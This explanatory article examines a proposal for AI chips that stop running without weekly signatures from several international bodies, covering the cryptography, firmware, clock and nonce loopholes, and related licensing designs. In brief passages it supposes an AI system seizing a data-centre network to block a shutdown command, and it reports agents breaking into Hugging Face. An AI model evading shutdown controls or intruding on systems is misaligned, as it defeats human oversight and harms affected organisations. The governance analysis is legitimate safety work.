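# AI Chips That Need Regular Signatures From Several International Bodies to Keep Running

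## The proposal and the basic ideas behind it

Most current AI systems run on specialised processors that companies install in large numbers in data centres. Developers need these chips to train and run models, so the available processing power, usually called compute, limits how much AI work they can do in a given time. Chips are also physical objects, and few firms can make the advanced ones. People who want a way to slow AI have therefore often focused on the hardware. One proposal, which nobody has built, would make large AI chips stop working unless several international bodies sign a renewal every week.

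Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the idea in *d/acc: one year later*, an essay mostly about other topics that he published on 5 January 2025. "d/acc" is his name for a programme of speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, without giving central authorities more power. He turned to AI chips because of the criticism of d/acc that he found most compelling. Critics argued that if strong AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all the defences, and somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work.

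### What Buterin proposed

Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, with a trusted chip, a small security component that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three valid digital signatures every week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. An AI chip controlled this way is a gated chip, the weekly permission is a heartbeat licence, and the bodies that hold the signing keys are the signers. The rule is 3-of-3 because all three must sign; a 2-of-3 rule would accept any two.

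The signatures would be device-independent, meaning that nothing in them ties them to a particular chip. A signature that works in one data centre would work in every other, so the signers could not in practice keep one machine running without keeping all of them running. Buterin adds that the chip could optionally require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Without some such requirement, the signers could privately give a week's signatures to a favoured user and let everyone else's chips stop.

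Buterin sketches the proposal in a few sentences. He does not name candidates for the three bodies, or say how a chip would detect that a week has passed or what should happen to chips already in service.

Buterin wants the world to be able to impose a soft pause, cutting its compute by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity more time to prepare. He values the delay highly because he thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work, though he offers no evidence for the ratio.

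Stopping every gated chip cuts compute by exactly the share those chips supply, so a 90% cut requires that they supply 90%, a condition he does not state. His text concerns newly produced hardware. Suppose that chipmakers gated every new AI chip from tomorrow, that no old chip retired, and that the world's AI compute doubled each year. Ungated chips would still supply half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. A 90% cut would become possible after about three years and four months, and a 99% cut after about six years and eight months. Faster growth or a recall of old chips would shorten the wait, but the scheme would still have to start long before anyone might want to use it.

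### His condition and his reasons

Buterin would first try legal liability, under which people harmed by an AI system could sue its users, the firms that deploy it and perhaps its developers. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over on the way to a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. He would turn to the chip scheme only if convinced that the world needs something more "muscular" than liability.

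Much of the design responds to two complaints about ordinary regulation. The first is that lawmakers tie rules too closely to current technology. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for $6 million, by Buterin's figure, and with newer models like OpenAI's o1, costs were shifting from training to everyday operation. The second complaint is that governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, even though Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

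He addresses the first problem through the chips themselves. He argues that AI quality has depended heavily on available compute across several generations, especially in the early versions of a new approach, so a tenfold to hundredfold reduction in compute could decide whether people stop a runaway system, whatever technique its makers used. The gate does not depend on how much a training run costs or what the chip is computing, so it would not need rewriting each time methods change.

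A government that orders a shutdown by law can exempt its military, but the signers cannot exempt anyone, because their signature works on every chip. This is a real advantage, though a government could still have a chipmaker produce chips for its army that run without signatures. Buterin proposes random inspections to deal with this sort of cheating, which would work here only if inspectors may enter military sites.

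He also expects the scheme to burden developers little until it is used, since a chip with a current licence works as normal. This depends on renewals arriving reliably. Restricting the scheme to industrial hardware and setting a modest goal of 90–99% avoids what he calls a "dystopian effort" to put kill switches in laptops or force harsh measures on small countries. He thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would also create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer devices. This seems the weakest of his reasons, since most laptops and phones are online every day anyway and their owners might never notice a weekly check.

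Buterin also values equal treatment. He describes American export controls on chips as resting on trust in one's own side and distrust of the other. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has urged the United States to race for a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept a limit on its machines. Buterin finds that risky and would rather limit everyone on the same terms, even though that requires difficult negotiation.

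He writes that both liability and the "hardware pause button" have gaps and are temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do now, and controls on industrial chips don't cover laptops. He thinks a pause makes sense because it would give time to build defences against hacking, engineered disease and mass deception.

### Keys, signatures and firmware

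The proposal relies on a kind of cryptography that banks and websites use every day. A signer creates a linked pair of numbers, keeps one (the private key) secret, and publishes the other (the public key). The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but cannot use that key to produce one.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows how this works. A signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps 7 as its private key. The message is the number of the current week, say 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A chip that receives it raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the week, so the chip keeps running. In week 5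 the old signature still yields 4, so the check fails and the chip needs the new signature, 14 (14 cubed is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5).

The calculation doesn't use the chip's serial number, so the same signatures, 16 and then 14, work for every chip. With three signers, each chip stores three public keys and makes three such checks. In the toy version, anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the private key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which no existing computer can factor in a useful time, and real schemes scramble the message before signing it. The example also assumes that the chip has the correct week and cannot accept an old signature as a fresh one, which is a separate problem.

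The check would probably sit in firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, so anyone who can replace the firmware can remove the check. Secure boot guards against this. When the chip powers on, code that nobody can alter after manufacture verifies the maker's signature on the firmware, and the chip does not start if the signature is invalid. An owner might still load an old version that the maker signed before adding the check or fixing a flaw in it. Rollback protection prevents this, commonly with a row of tiny fuses. The chip permanently burns one fuse at each important update and rejects any firmware whose version number is lower than the number of burned fuses.

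Attestation lets an outsider find out what a chip is running without opening it. The chip uses its own private key to sign a report on its identity and firmware. The inspector's request includes a nonce, a random number used only once, so that the owner cannot reply with an old report. These reports could supplement the random inspections that Buterin has in mind.

All of this involves the chipmaker, which his sketch leaves out. The chipmaker's signing key can approve firmware that lacks the gate, either for every chip or, if the firmware checks serial numbers, for one customer's chips. If the chipmaker did this, the all-or-nothing property would fail even though the three signers had done nothing wrong. A trusted chip with permanently fixed code would avoid this, but nobody could correct a mistake in the code.

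### Why a missing signal and not an "off" command

Under a heartbeat licence, a chip stops when it receives no renewal, so cutting it off from the signers does not keep it running. Railways use the same principle in the dead man's pedal, which brakes the train when the driver's foot comes off it. The signers could instead send an "off" command in an emergency, but an owner who wanted to go on computing could block it by unplugging a cable or filtering the network traffic. An AI system that had gained control of the data centre's network could also block the command.

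The drawback is that the signers have to act every week just to keep the chips running, and a lost key, a network failure or a quarrel among them has the same effect as a decision to pause. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a single signer can stop the chips by doing nothing. The stop delay, the time between the last signature and the moment the chips stop, could also be as long as a week, because a licence that has already been issued stays valid until its week ends. An "off" command, by contrast, takes effect as soon as it gets through.

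### Earlier ideas, and the calls to slow AI since

Buterin did not claim to have invented the hardware pause, and he pointed to existing proposals to register AI hardware and verify its location. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry et al., February 2024), published eleven months before his essay, discussed sharing control over compute among several parties so that none could decide alone. Other compute governance researchers had worked on chips that each need their own signed licence for a set amount of use. In Buterin's version, one signature serves all chips together, which deliberately rules out case-by-case approval.

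In December 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on building data centres. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. Buterin disagreed in a reply on X. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), he argued that the effective course was to prepare the ability to cut 90–99% of computing power at a critical moment, rather than just slow down at once. He again distinguished very large clusters from consumer hardware. In a public debate in March 2026, according to a second-hand report by Coinlive, he said that reaching human-level AI in eight years would be safer than in four, but doubted that humanity could choose the longer path.

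In July 2026 two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", under which the government could order a company to turn off a model. Experts who spoke to USA Today raised difficulties that are also relevant to Buterin's scheme. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, pointed out that the small program that turns a model into an agent can switch to another company's model when one is turned off. Requiring signatures on the chips would affect all companies at once and so largely avoid this problem, except where hardware without the requirement remains. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, doubted that a company would ever use its own kill switch, because doing so would anger customers and create legal risk. Buterin's signers would not bear a data centre's losses themselves, but those who did would surely complain to them.

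On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that he cited early signs of self-improving AI and the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, and that his rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed that the pace should slow. Amodei's plan has three stages: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among laboratories in democratic countries and, eventually, some international coordination that includes China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused and Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". Their responses make any scheme with international signers less likely to succeed, since it would need at least the tolerance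 of both governments.

In a second essay, at the end of November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage and argues instead that developers should pause research as soon as possible and governments should then try to negotiate an international slowdown. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Amodei's principles for legislation, which include audits and a speed limit on AI self-improvement. These principles place duties on companies and do not involve any mechanism in the hardware.

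Others did go back to the hardware. In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). During the pause, factories would make only chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. In November David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued in Fortune that stopping AI is possible but requires targeting the chips (Krueger (2026), *The midterms weren't really about data centers*).

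Buterin has changed his position on one point. He had told Sanders that the thing to prepare was an emergency cut, but eleven months later, on 8 November 2026, he wrote that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good". This was days after local votes on data centres in ten American states. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, lists his three reasons. The delay would be short, because better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. The extra time would help strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological risks. Science would lose much less than a year for each year of slower AI, since many things besides AI hold research back.

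As reported in the press, neither this post nor his reply to Sanders changes the signature scheme he proposed in January 2025, with its three signers, weekly interval and single signature for all chips. However, his argument about algorithms somewhat weakens the case for the scheme. If better methods can make up for smaller data centres within a few years, they also let people do more with the 1–10% of compute that a soft pause leaves running, so the same percentage cut would hold AI back less each year.

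## A signature that authorizes every chip or none

Buterin did not specify a protocol, so the one below is a reconstruction. It borrows from drand, a public service in which a group of organisations jointly signs a new number every few seconds, and from internet standards for showing that a message is recent. Steps and calculations with no named source are inferences from his sketch.

### One week of the protocol

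In week 105, for example, the signers sign the number 105, written in eight bytes, together with a fixed label that prevents a signature made for another purpose from passing as a licence. Anyone can calculate the week number by dividing the seconds since the scheme began by 604,800 (the seconds in a week), rounding down and adding one. drand's specification, *Concepts*, uses the same formula with a shorter period.

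Each signer checks the number against its own clock, decides whether the chips should go on running, and then signs and publishes its signature. Anyone, such as a data centre operator, can download the signatures and pass them to the chips. Nobody has to trust the people who relay them, because changing a single bit makes verification fail. A memory stick can carry the signatures to chips with no internet connection.

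The chip checks the signatures against the public keys it holds and compares 105 with the highest number it has accepted, which should be 104. Since 105 is higher, the chip stores it and adds a week to its allowance. If no valid signature for 106 arrives before the allowance runs out, the chip stops.

A chip can measure its allowance in time or in work done. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a form of offline licensing in which each chip needs its own licence, and gives the example of a licence for 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.65 gigahertz, that licence lasts almost exactly a week. Slowing the clock makes it last longer but doesn't let the chip do any more work.

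The signing itself is a solved problem. drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) describes a network that has published a signature every three seconds since August 2023, in a mode where anyone can predict the message of a future round. A weekly licence needs only 52 signatures a year. But drand's members sign round numbers to produce public randomness and have little reason to withhold a signature, whereas Buterin's signers are meant to be able to withhold theirs.

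### Three signatures or one

The simplest version sends the chip three separate signatures made with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve method. The alternative, BLS (Boneh-Lynn-Shacham), lets anyone merge several signatures into one.

A simplified example with ordinary numbers shows how the merging works. Suppose that scrambling the week's number gives 10, and that the signers' private keys are 3, 5 and 9. Each signer multiplies 10 by its key, which gives 30, 50 and 90. Anyone can add these to get 170, the same result a single signer with the key 17 (3 + 5 + 9) would produce. With ordinary numbers, anyone could also divide 170 by 10 and learn the combined key. The real scheme instead uses points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to do that division. An operation called a pairing lets the chip confirm that the multiplication was correct, using only the public keys.

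Merging the signatures could let one signer cheat. The chip adds up the three public keys, so the last signer to announce its key could choose one that cancels out the other two and then sign alone for all three. *BLS Signatures*, a draft internet standard (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), calls this a rogue key attack. One defence is to make each signer prove that it holds the private key behind its public key by producing a signature with that private key. A signer who had built its public key to cancel the others would not know the matching private key, so it would fail this test.

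Threshold signing goes further and gives the chip only one public key to store. Each signer holds a share of one private key, and none holds the key itself. Suppose the key is 7 and the rule is 2-of-3. The shares are points on a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 2 each step, so the signers hold 9, 11 and 13. Each signer multiplies its share by the same scrambled message, 10, which gives partial signatures of 90, 110 and 130. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives 70, the key times the message, and any other pair can also be combined to give 70. No one can work out where the line starts from one partial signature alone. For a 3-of-3 rule, the signers use a curve that takes three points to determine.

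The draft standard gives sizes and laptop timings for single signatures. The figures for three signers follow from them.

| Method | Signature data sent to the chip | Keys stored on the chip | Time to check on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ECDSA signatures | 192 bytes | 96 bytes | about 0.24 milliseconds |
| Three BLS signatures, unmerged | 144 bytes | 288 bytes | about 8.1 milliseconds |
| Three BLS signatures merged into one | 48 bytes | 288 bytes | about 2.7 milliseconds |
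| One threshold BLS signature | 48 bytes | 96 bytes | about 2.7 milliseconds |

All of these are fast enough for a weekly check. Even a security processor a thousand times slower than a laptop would finish the slowest in under ten seconds. ECDSA has the advantage of small, well-tested circuits.

The stronger reason to choose threshold signing is that international bodies merge, lose funding or withdraw, while a public key built into a chip stays there for the chip's whole life. In drand, an existing group can pass new shares to a different group without changing the public key, so users notice nothing. Chips with three fixed ECDSA keys could not accept a replacement signer. However, a group's old shares still add up to the same private key, so former signers who secretly kept enough of them could go on issuing licences.

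drand's signers also create their shares jointly, so that the complete private key never exists in one place. A chipmaker that generated the key and then divided it up could keep a copy.

### Whether a signer can still single out a chip

In a narrow sense, the design guarantees that a signature authorizes every chip or none. The check depends only on the number, the signature and what the chip already stores, so two chips that store the same data and run the same code must get the same result from the same 48 bytes.

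A signer could favour some chips only if they differed from the rest, and the easiest way to make them differ is to give them separate keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that stealing one key does not unlock every chip. That is sensible for a licensing scheme, but it would let Buterin's signers renew one batch and not another. Using a single set of keys for every gated chip, fixed in the circuit pattern, would prevent this. However, anyone who stole enough private keys could then unlock every chip, and the maker could not replace the public keys on chips already sold. A future quantum computer that could break the signature method could also unlock every chip.

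Inspectors can check the circuit pattern, and Petrie suggests doing so by taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of chips carried a different key, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only one in ten thousand did, inspectors would have to destroy about 30,000 expensive chips for the same chance of finding one. A batch that went straight from the factory to an army might never be sampled.

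Firmware could also let some chips avoid the signature requirement, because even identical firmware on every chip can contain a line that exempts certain serial numbers. Inspectors would therefore have to read the code and confirm that the chips run exactly what they read. If the code isn't permanently fixed, the chips could accept new firmware only when the maker and all three signers have signed it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on chips that enforce agreed rules, describes a similar idea, in which several parties jointly approve firmware and renew it through periodic broadcasts.

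A factory could leave the gate out of some chips or add a hidden bypass. Imaging a sample of the chips helps here too, with the same limits.

The chip should accept only a signed message that contains a single number. If the message had room for another field, such as a range of serial numbers, the signers could start using it to authorize some chips and not others.

The signature method also matters because ordinary ECDSA includes a random value in each signature, so a signer can produce many valid signatures for the same number. A signer and a chipmaker working together could exploit this by building some chips that accept only signatures with a secret pattern. BLS, by contrast, allows only one valid signature for each key and message. Cloudflare's *randomness generation*, which documents drand, similarly explains that nobody can present two different signatures for the same round.

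Because week 130's message is predictable in week 105, the signers could also secretly sign the next year's messages in advance and give the signatures to a favoured user, whose chips would then keep running through a pause. drand's original mode includes the previous signature in each new message, but this would not help, because signers working together can produce the whole chain themselves.

### How a chip knows the week

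The hardest part of the scheme is telling a fresh signature from an old one. Devices that report on their own state raise the same problem. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, covers three solutions: synchronised clocks, nonces, and numbered epochs that a central source broadcasts. Buterin's weekly signature is an example of the third.

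The standard warns that an attacker who can tamper with epoch numbers may hold every participant in one epoch forever, "effectively freezing time". It adds that detecting dropped or reordered messages does not stop an attacker from delaying them. For a gated chip, the likely attacker is the owner, who controls every wire into the chip and can delay a signature indefinitely.

A chip with no clock could run for the first year of a pause on signatures published before the pause began. For example, it might leave the factory in week 1 and sit in a warehouse for a year while the signers publish 52 signatures. If the signers then begin a pause, the owner can switch the chip on and give it the signature for week 1, which lets it run for a week, then the signature for week 2, and so on through all 52. The rule that each number must be higher than the last does not prevent this, because the owner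 presents the signatures in order.

A cleverer signature cannot solve this. A chip that has been unplugged for a year holds the same information as when it was unplugged, so it must respond to any data its owner sends just as it would have a year earlier. To behave differently, it needs either a clock that keeps running while the power is off or a nonce, which lets it require an answer that nobody could have prepared earlier.

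The damage from the loophole depends on how many chips sit idle. A chip that runs all the time uses a signature every week and never builds up a stock. The counting rule lets each chip run for at most as many weeks as the signers have signed, so an owner can save computing time for use during a pause but cannot increase the total. If chips that had been idle for a year made up 5% of the world's compute, a one-year pause could cut compute by at most 95%. Owners who expected a pause would have a reason to store spare chips, though this would be expensive.

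New chips are a worse problem, because a chip that left the factory in week 157 with its counter at zero could use the entire public archive to run for three years. The maker therefore has to set each chip's counter to the current week before shipping it.

Owners can also stockpile unused licences under Petrie's 2024 design. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after the chip sends a signed report showing that it has used its old ones. Buterin's signers cannot do this, because they cannot withhold signatures from just one owner. Inspectors could instead visit warehouses and load the latest signature onto every idle chip. Each chip would then reject all earlier signatures, so any saved ones would be useless.

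After an interruption, the signers should skip the missed weeks and sign only the current one. When drand stalls, its members sign all the missed rounds as fast as they can. If Buterin's signers did that after a year's pause, they would release 52 licences at once, and the owner of any chip without a clock could save them to use during the next pause.

#### A protected clock

A chip with a reliable clock rejects any number that does not match the date. This closes the loophole for idle chips while keeping the signature the same for every chip. The flexHEG memo lists a tamper-protected real-time clock, and batteries so that the security parts do not depend on outside power.

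The owner has physical possession of the clock and a strong reason to slow it down or reset it. Ordinary inaccuracy matters much less, because a quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by only about ten minutes after a year, and the period is a week. Batteries also run out. If a chip with a dead battery stops for good, the owner loses an expensive machine because of a cheap part. If somebody can restart it, that person can also refuse to restart a particular chip.

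#### A permanent counter

A chip without a clock can at least avoid using the same signature twice. To do so, it must keep its highest number when the power goes off. Otherwise it would accept this week's signature again after every restart, and could run on it forever. Storing the number in ordinary flash memory is not safe because, as Petrie's 2024 paper explains, an owner could copy the old contents and put them back later.

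One-time fuses, like those used for rollback protection, avoid this. A chip that burns one fuse per weekly epoch uses 260 in five years. Petrie guesses that current chips may have tens or hundreds of spare bits, so it is unclear whether existing hardware has room. The chip should also check that each fuse has burned before adding to its allowance, since an owner might block the high voltage that burning requires.

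If a chip restarts mid-week and accepts the current number again, its owner can restart it every week and never need a new signature. If it refuses the number, a brief power cut shuts it down until the following week. The chip could instead split the weekly allowance into seven daily parts and burn a fuse at the start of each, so that a restart loses at most one day of operation. That takes 1,820 fuses over five years, close to the 2,000 bits that Petrie's 2025 paper allows for daily licences.

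Counters prevent reuse, but they do nothing about the year of unused signatures in the warehouse example.

#### Nonces

Here the chip itself produces the nonce and accepts only a signature that covers it, so an old signature won't work. Petrie's 2025 design works this way, and each chip has many small circuits that each send their own nonce. He estimates that with nonces of 128 random bits, the chance of an accidental repeat is about 1 in 10^25, even after 36 trillion licences.

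However, the reply now works on only one chip, so the signers could answer one owner's requests and ignore another's, which turns Buterin's scheme into offline licensing. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft on broadcasting signed time signals to devices without clocks, describes the same conflict. A marker without a nonce can be stored and broadcast to every device, but one that repeats a device's nonce cannot be reused for other devices.

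Nonces also require every chip to send data out, about 10 kilobytes in Petrie's design. He notes that this may worry owners who have cut their data centres off from the internet. The extra computing is trivial, since a laptop could sign for ten million chips with ECDSA in about six minutes.

One way to reduce the conflict is to use the nonce only to ask for the date. The chip would send a random number to several independent time services and accept the date if enough of them agreed. The weekly licence would stay a bare number that works everywhere. A time service could still refuse to answer, but it could not easily tell which chip was asking, and an owner could turn to another service. The chip would have to trust the services, and an owner who controlled enough of them could make it accept an old date. Birkholz and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which a device uses its own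 nonce to fetch a shared time signal.

### Putting many nonces under one signature

Another compromise is to collect the nonces of all chips and sign them together. The usual tool is a hash tree. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can practically find other data with the same fingerprint. A server pairs up the nonces, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one value, the root, remains. The signers sign the root together with the week's number.

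Each chip then needs the signed root and the fingerprints that connect its nonce to that root. In a batch of ten million chips, each chip needs 24 fingerprints of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes, plus the signature. The chip recomputes the 24 hashes, checks that the result matches the root and verifies the signature. The signers sign only once a week, and either every chip in the batch gets a licence or none does.

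The weak point is that a chip can be left out of the batch. The server that builds the tree or the data centre operator who forwards the requests could omit its nonce. The signers could also refuse to sign any root that included requests from a certain country. Random nonces do not identify their owners, but the network address or account that sent them might.

Collecting nonces publicly would make omissions visible. Owners could post their nonces on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, and a fixed rule could require the batch to include every nonce posted before Sunday noon. Anyone could then rebuild the tree and compare its root with the signed one. Fake nonces would not matter much, since they would only make the tree larger. But the chips would not check whether the signers had followed the rule. If the signers secretly signed a second tree containing only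 their friends' nonces, the friends' chips would accept it. To prevent that, each chip would have to verify a proof that its root came from the full public list.

With batching, a chip that loses its nonce in a power cut must also wait up to a week for the next batch. Hourly batches would shorten the wait, but the signers would have to sign 168 times a week, almost certainly by machine. The chip must also keep only one nonce open at a time, or its owner could get a year's worth of requests signed in a single week.

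### What proof of publication adds

The optional proof of publication in *d/acc* would stop the signers from privately supplying signatures to a favoured user, but it may be most useful against a single dishonest signer.

Suppose the rule is 3-of-3 and two signers publish their signatures on time. The third sends its signature only to its own government. That government then has all three signatures, so its chips keep running while everybody else's stop. Changing the signing order does not help, because somebody always has to sign last. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two signers could still do this together, but one could not do it alone because the two published signatures would be enough for everyone.

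If each chip requires proof of publication, the last signer has to put its signature on the public record before anyone can use it, and then everyone can copy it. The requirement also addresses signatures made in advance, since a licence for a future week would be useless until it was public.

Some of the technology for this already exists. drand's *Verifying the `quicknet` beacons on Ethereum* (2025) explains that, since an upgrade called Pectra, programs on Ethereum can check the kind of signature that drand uses. Such a program could verify each week's licence and record it, and the chip would then need a proof that the record exists. This type of proof can be short and quick to check, so the chip would not have to follow the whole blockchain. The proof would not need to keep the licence secret, because the licence is public.

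The proof does not establish the current date. A proof that the signers published week 1's licence is still valid a year later, so the owner of the warehouse chip could supply 52 old signatures with 52 old proofs. The blocks carry dates, but a chip without a clock cannot check whether a block is the newest. An isolated chip might also accept a false branch of the blockchain that people with enough old validator keys had signed in private, since it has no other source for comparison. The chips would depend on the blockchain as well as the signers, so a failure of either would stop them.

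### How long the chips run after the last signature

For chips with a protected clock, the stop delay depends on when the signers publish and whether the chips allow a grace period. Publishing a licence before its week begins leaves time to deliver it, and a grace period lets chips run for a while on the previous week's licence. Birkholz and colleagues recommend accepting both the current and the previous epoch where messages travel slowly. For each choice, the last column of the table shows the time between the signers' decision to pause and the moment the chips stop, which depends on when in the cycle they decide.

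| Schedule | From last signature to stop | From decision to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, signed as the week begins, no grace | 7 days | 0 to 7 days |
| Weekly, signed two days early, no grace | 9 days | 2 to 9 days |
| Weekly, signed as the week begins, one week of grace | 14 days | 7 to 14 days |
| Weekly, signed two days early, one week of grace | 16 days | 9 to 16 days |
| Daily, signed as the day begins, no grace | 1 day | 0 to 1 day |

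A full week of grace doubles the delay in the simplest case, and adding early signing makes it more than twice as long. A dangerous AI system could do a lot in 16 days. Signing in advance also means the signers cannot take back a published licence, whatever they learn in the meantime.

Chips that rely on a counter alone have no firm limit on how much running time they can save up. If a chip spends 2% of its time switched off for repairs, and its allowance counts only running time, it gains about one spare week a year. After three years it could run for about three weeks longer than a chip that never stopped. These small reserves would let some data centres keep running weeks after others had shut down.

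Daily signing would cut the delay to a day, and drand's record suggests that the cryptography could easily handle it. But it would leave only hours to repair a broken connection or a failed signing machine before working chips began to stop. For this reason, Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. A week-long licence allows more time for repairs but slows the response to an emergency, and a grace period increases both effects.

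## Published designs for a chip that stops without a licence

Buterin's essay contains no chip design, but other researchers have published several for the related purpose of stopping a chip when its owner lacks a regulator's approval. Most use offline licensing, in which each chip needs its own licence. The designs differ mainly in where they place the licence check, which affects how hard the check is to remove and how long it would take to build. None of the evidence for these designs comes from a large working system, and the figures for cost and time are estimates.

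### Licence, meter and throttle

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed offline licensing as a way for the United States to export chips that it would otherwise restrict. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a signed file that permits a certain amount of work. The meter counts the work, and the throttle slows or stops the chip when the permitted amount runs out.

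The meter could count clock cycles, energy, arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, or traffic between chips. A limit on traffic between chips would mostly affect models too large for one chip, and developers could respond by rewriting their programs to communicate less. A limit on clock cycles is the better choice for an on-off gate like Buterin's because it applies equally to every program, so an owner cannot avoid it by changing what the chip computes.

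*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 proposed mechanisms and reports that a chip under the RAND scheme drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. That remaining 1% limits how much a soft pause can cut compute. Even if gated chips supplied all of the world's AI compute, the cut would be 99%, the top of Buterin's range. If they supplied 95%, it would be about 94%. A designer could choose a lower floor, but a chip that still runs slowly can report faults and load a new licence, which would help owners restart their machines after a long pause.

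Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to switch on certain functions of a processor. If one of those licences fails, the customer loses an extra function, whereas a failure under the RAND scheme would disable nearly the whole chip. Customers would therefore have far more reason to complain about failures and to look for a way round the check.

### A licence check in firmware

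In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version in detail. He wanted chipmakers to be able to add it by firmware update, even to chips they had already sold.

Each licence contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the chip's identity number and a licence number. Suppose a chip has used licence 11 and its owner supplies licence 12. After secure boot, the firmware checks that the identity number matches the chip, that 12 is higher than 11, that the number of cycles is reasonable (not negative, for example) and that the signature is valid under the regulator's public key. If the licence passes, the firmware permanently records that the chip has used licence 12 and adds the cycles to an allowance that falls as the chip runs.

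When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks its memory for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error and does no more computing. Owners can store several licences on the chip to avoid interruptions.

Petrie chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can count them. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so the firmware can compare them to detect tampering. If the readings disagree, the firmware should penalise the owner, for example by cancelling the rest of the allowance.

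The allowance disappears whenever the chip loses power. A chip that restarts three days into a week-long licence loses the other four days and needs a new licence. Shorter licences would waste less, but each one uses up some of the chip's permanent memory. With 100 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, a chip that is to last five years needs licences of at least 18 days, and a single badly timed restart could waste more than two weeks.

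Petrie also describes a variant for chips without suitable memory. At each start, the chip creates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs it. This avoids the fuses but requires a regulator's server to respond every time a chip restarts anywhere in the world.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the chipmaker signs. Petrie thinks it important that the chipmaker not decide who gets a licence, because it might approve customers to avoid bad publicity. He also suggests that several regulators sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that someone who stole one key could not issue licences. The chipmaker could still replace the regulators' keys in a firmware update. That may be acceptable for an American export rule, since American law binds the large American chipmakers, but not for a scheme with international signers.

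Old firmware is another weakness. Rollback protection only blocks versions older than the minimum stored on the chip. Chips running a flawed version can keep using it indefinitely if their owner doesn't update them. An owner who expected a pause could leave some chips on an old version and wait for someone to find a flaw.

Petrie also leaves the chipmaker to decide how the chip halts and how often it compares its meter with its allowance. He can only guess how hard this would be to implement, because chipmakers do not publish enough about their firmware. He thinks it would be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to its graphics cards in 2021, since a licence check does not have to recognise what program is running.

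### A dedicated security module

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes a hardened module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and software were valid and current and, where the rules require one, the chip had a current licence. Owners would therefore have to replace old firmware once the maker fixed a flaw in it.

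This gives a second off switch to whoever decides which version is current. A chipmaker could declare an old version out of date and withhold the new one from some customers, whose chips would then stop despite having a valid licence. In Buterin's scheme, the chipmaker would in effect become a fourth signer, and one that could single out customers. To prevent this, the signers would have to approve updates as well as licences.

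CNAS distinguishes three settings by how far an attacker will go. In the first, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In the second, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In the third, which is openly adversarial, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

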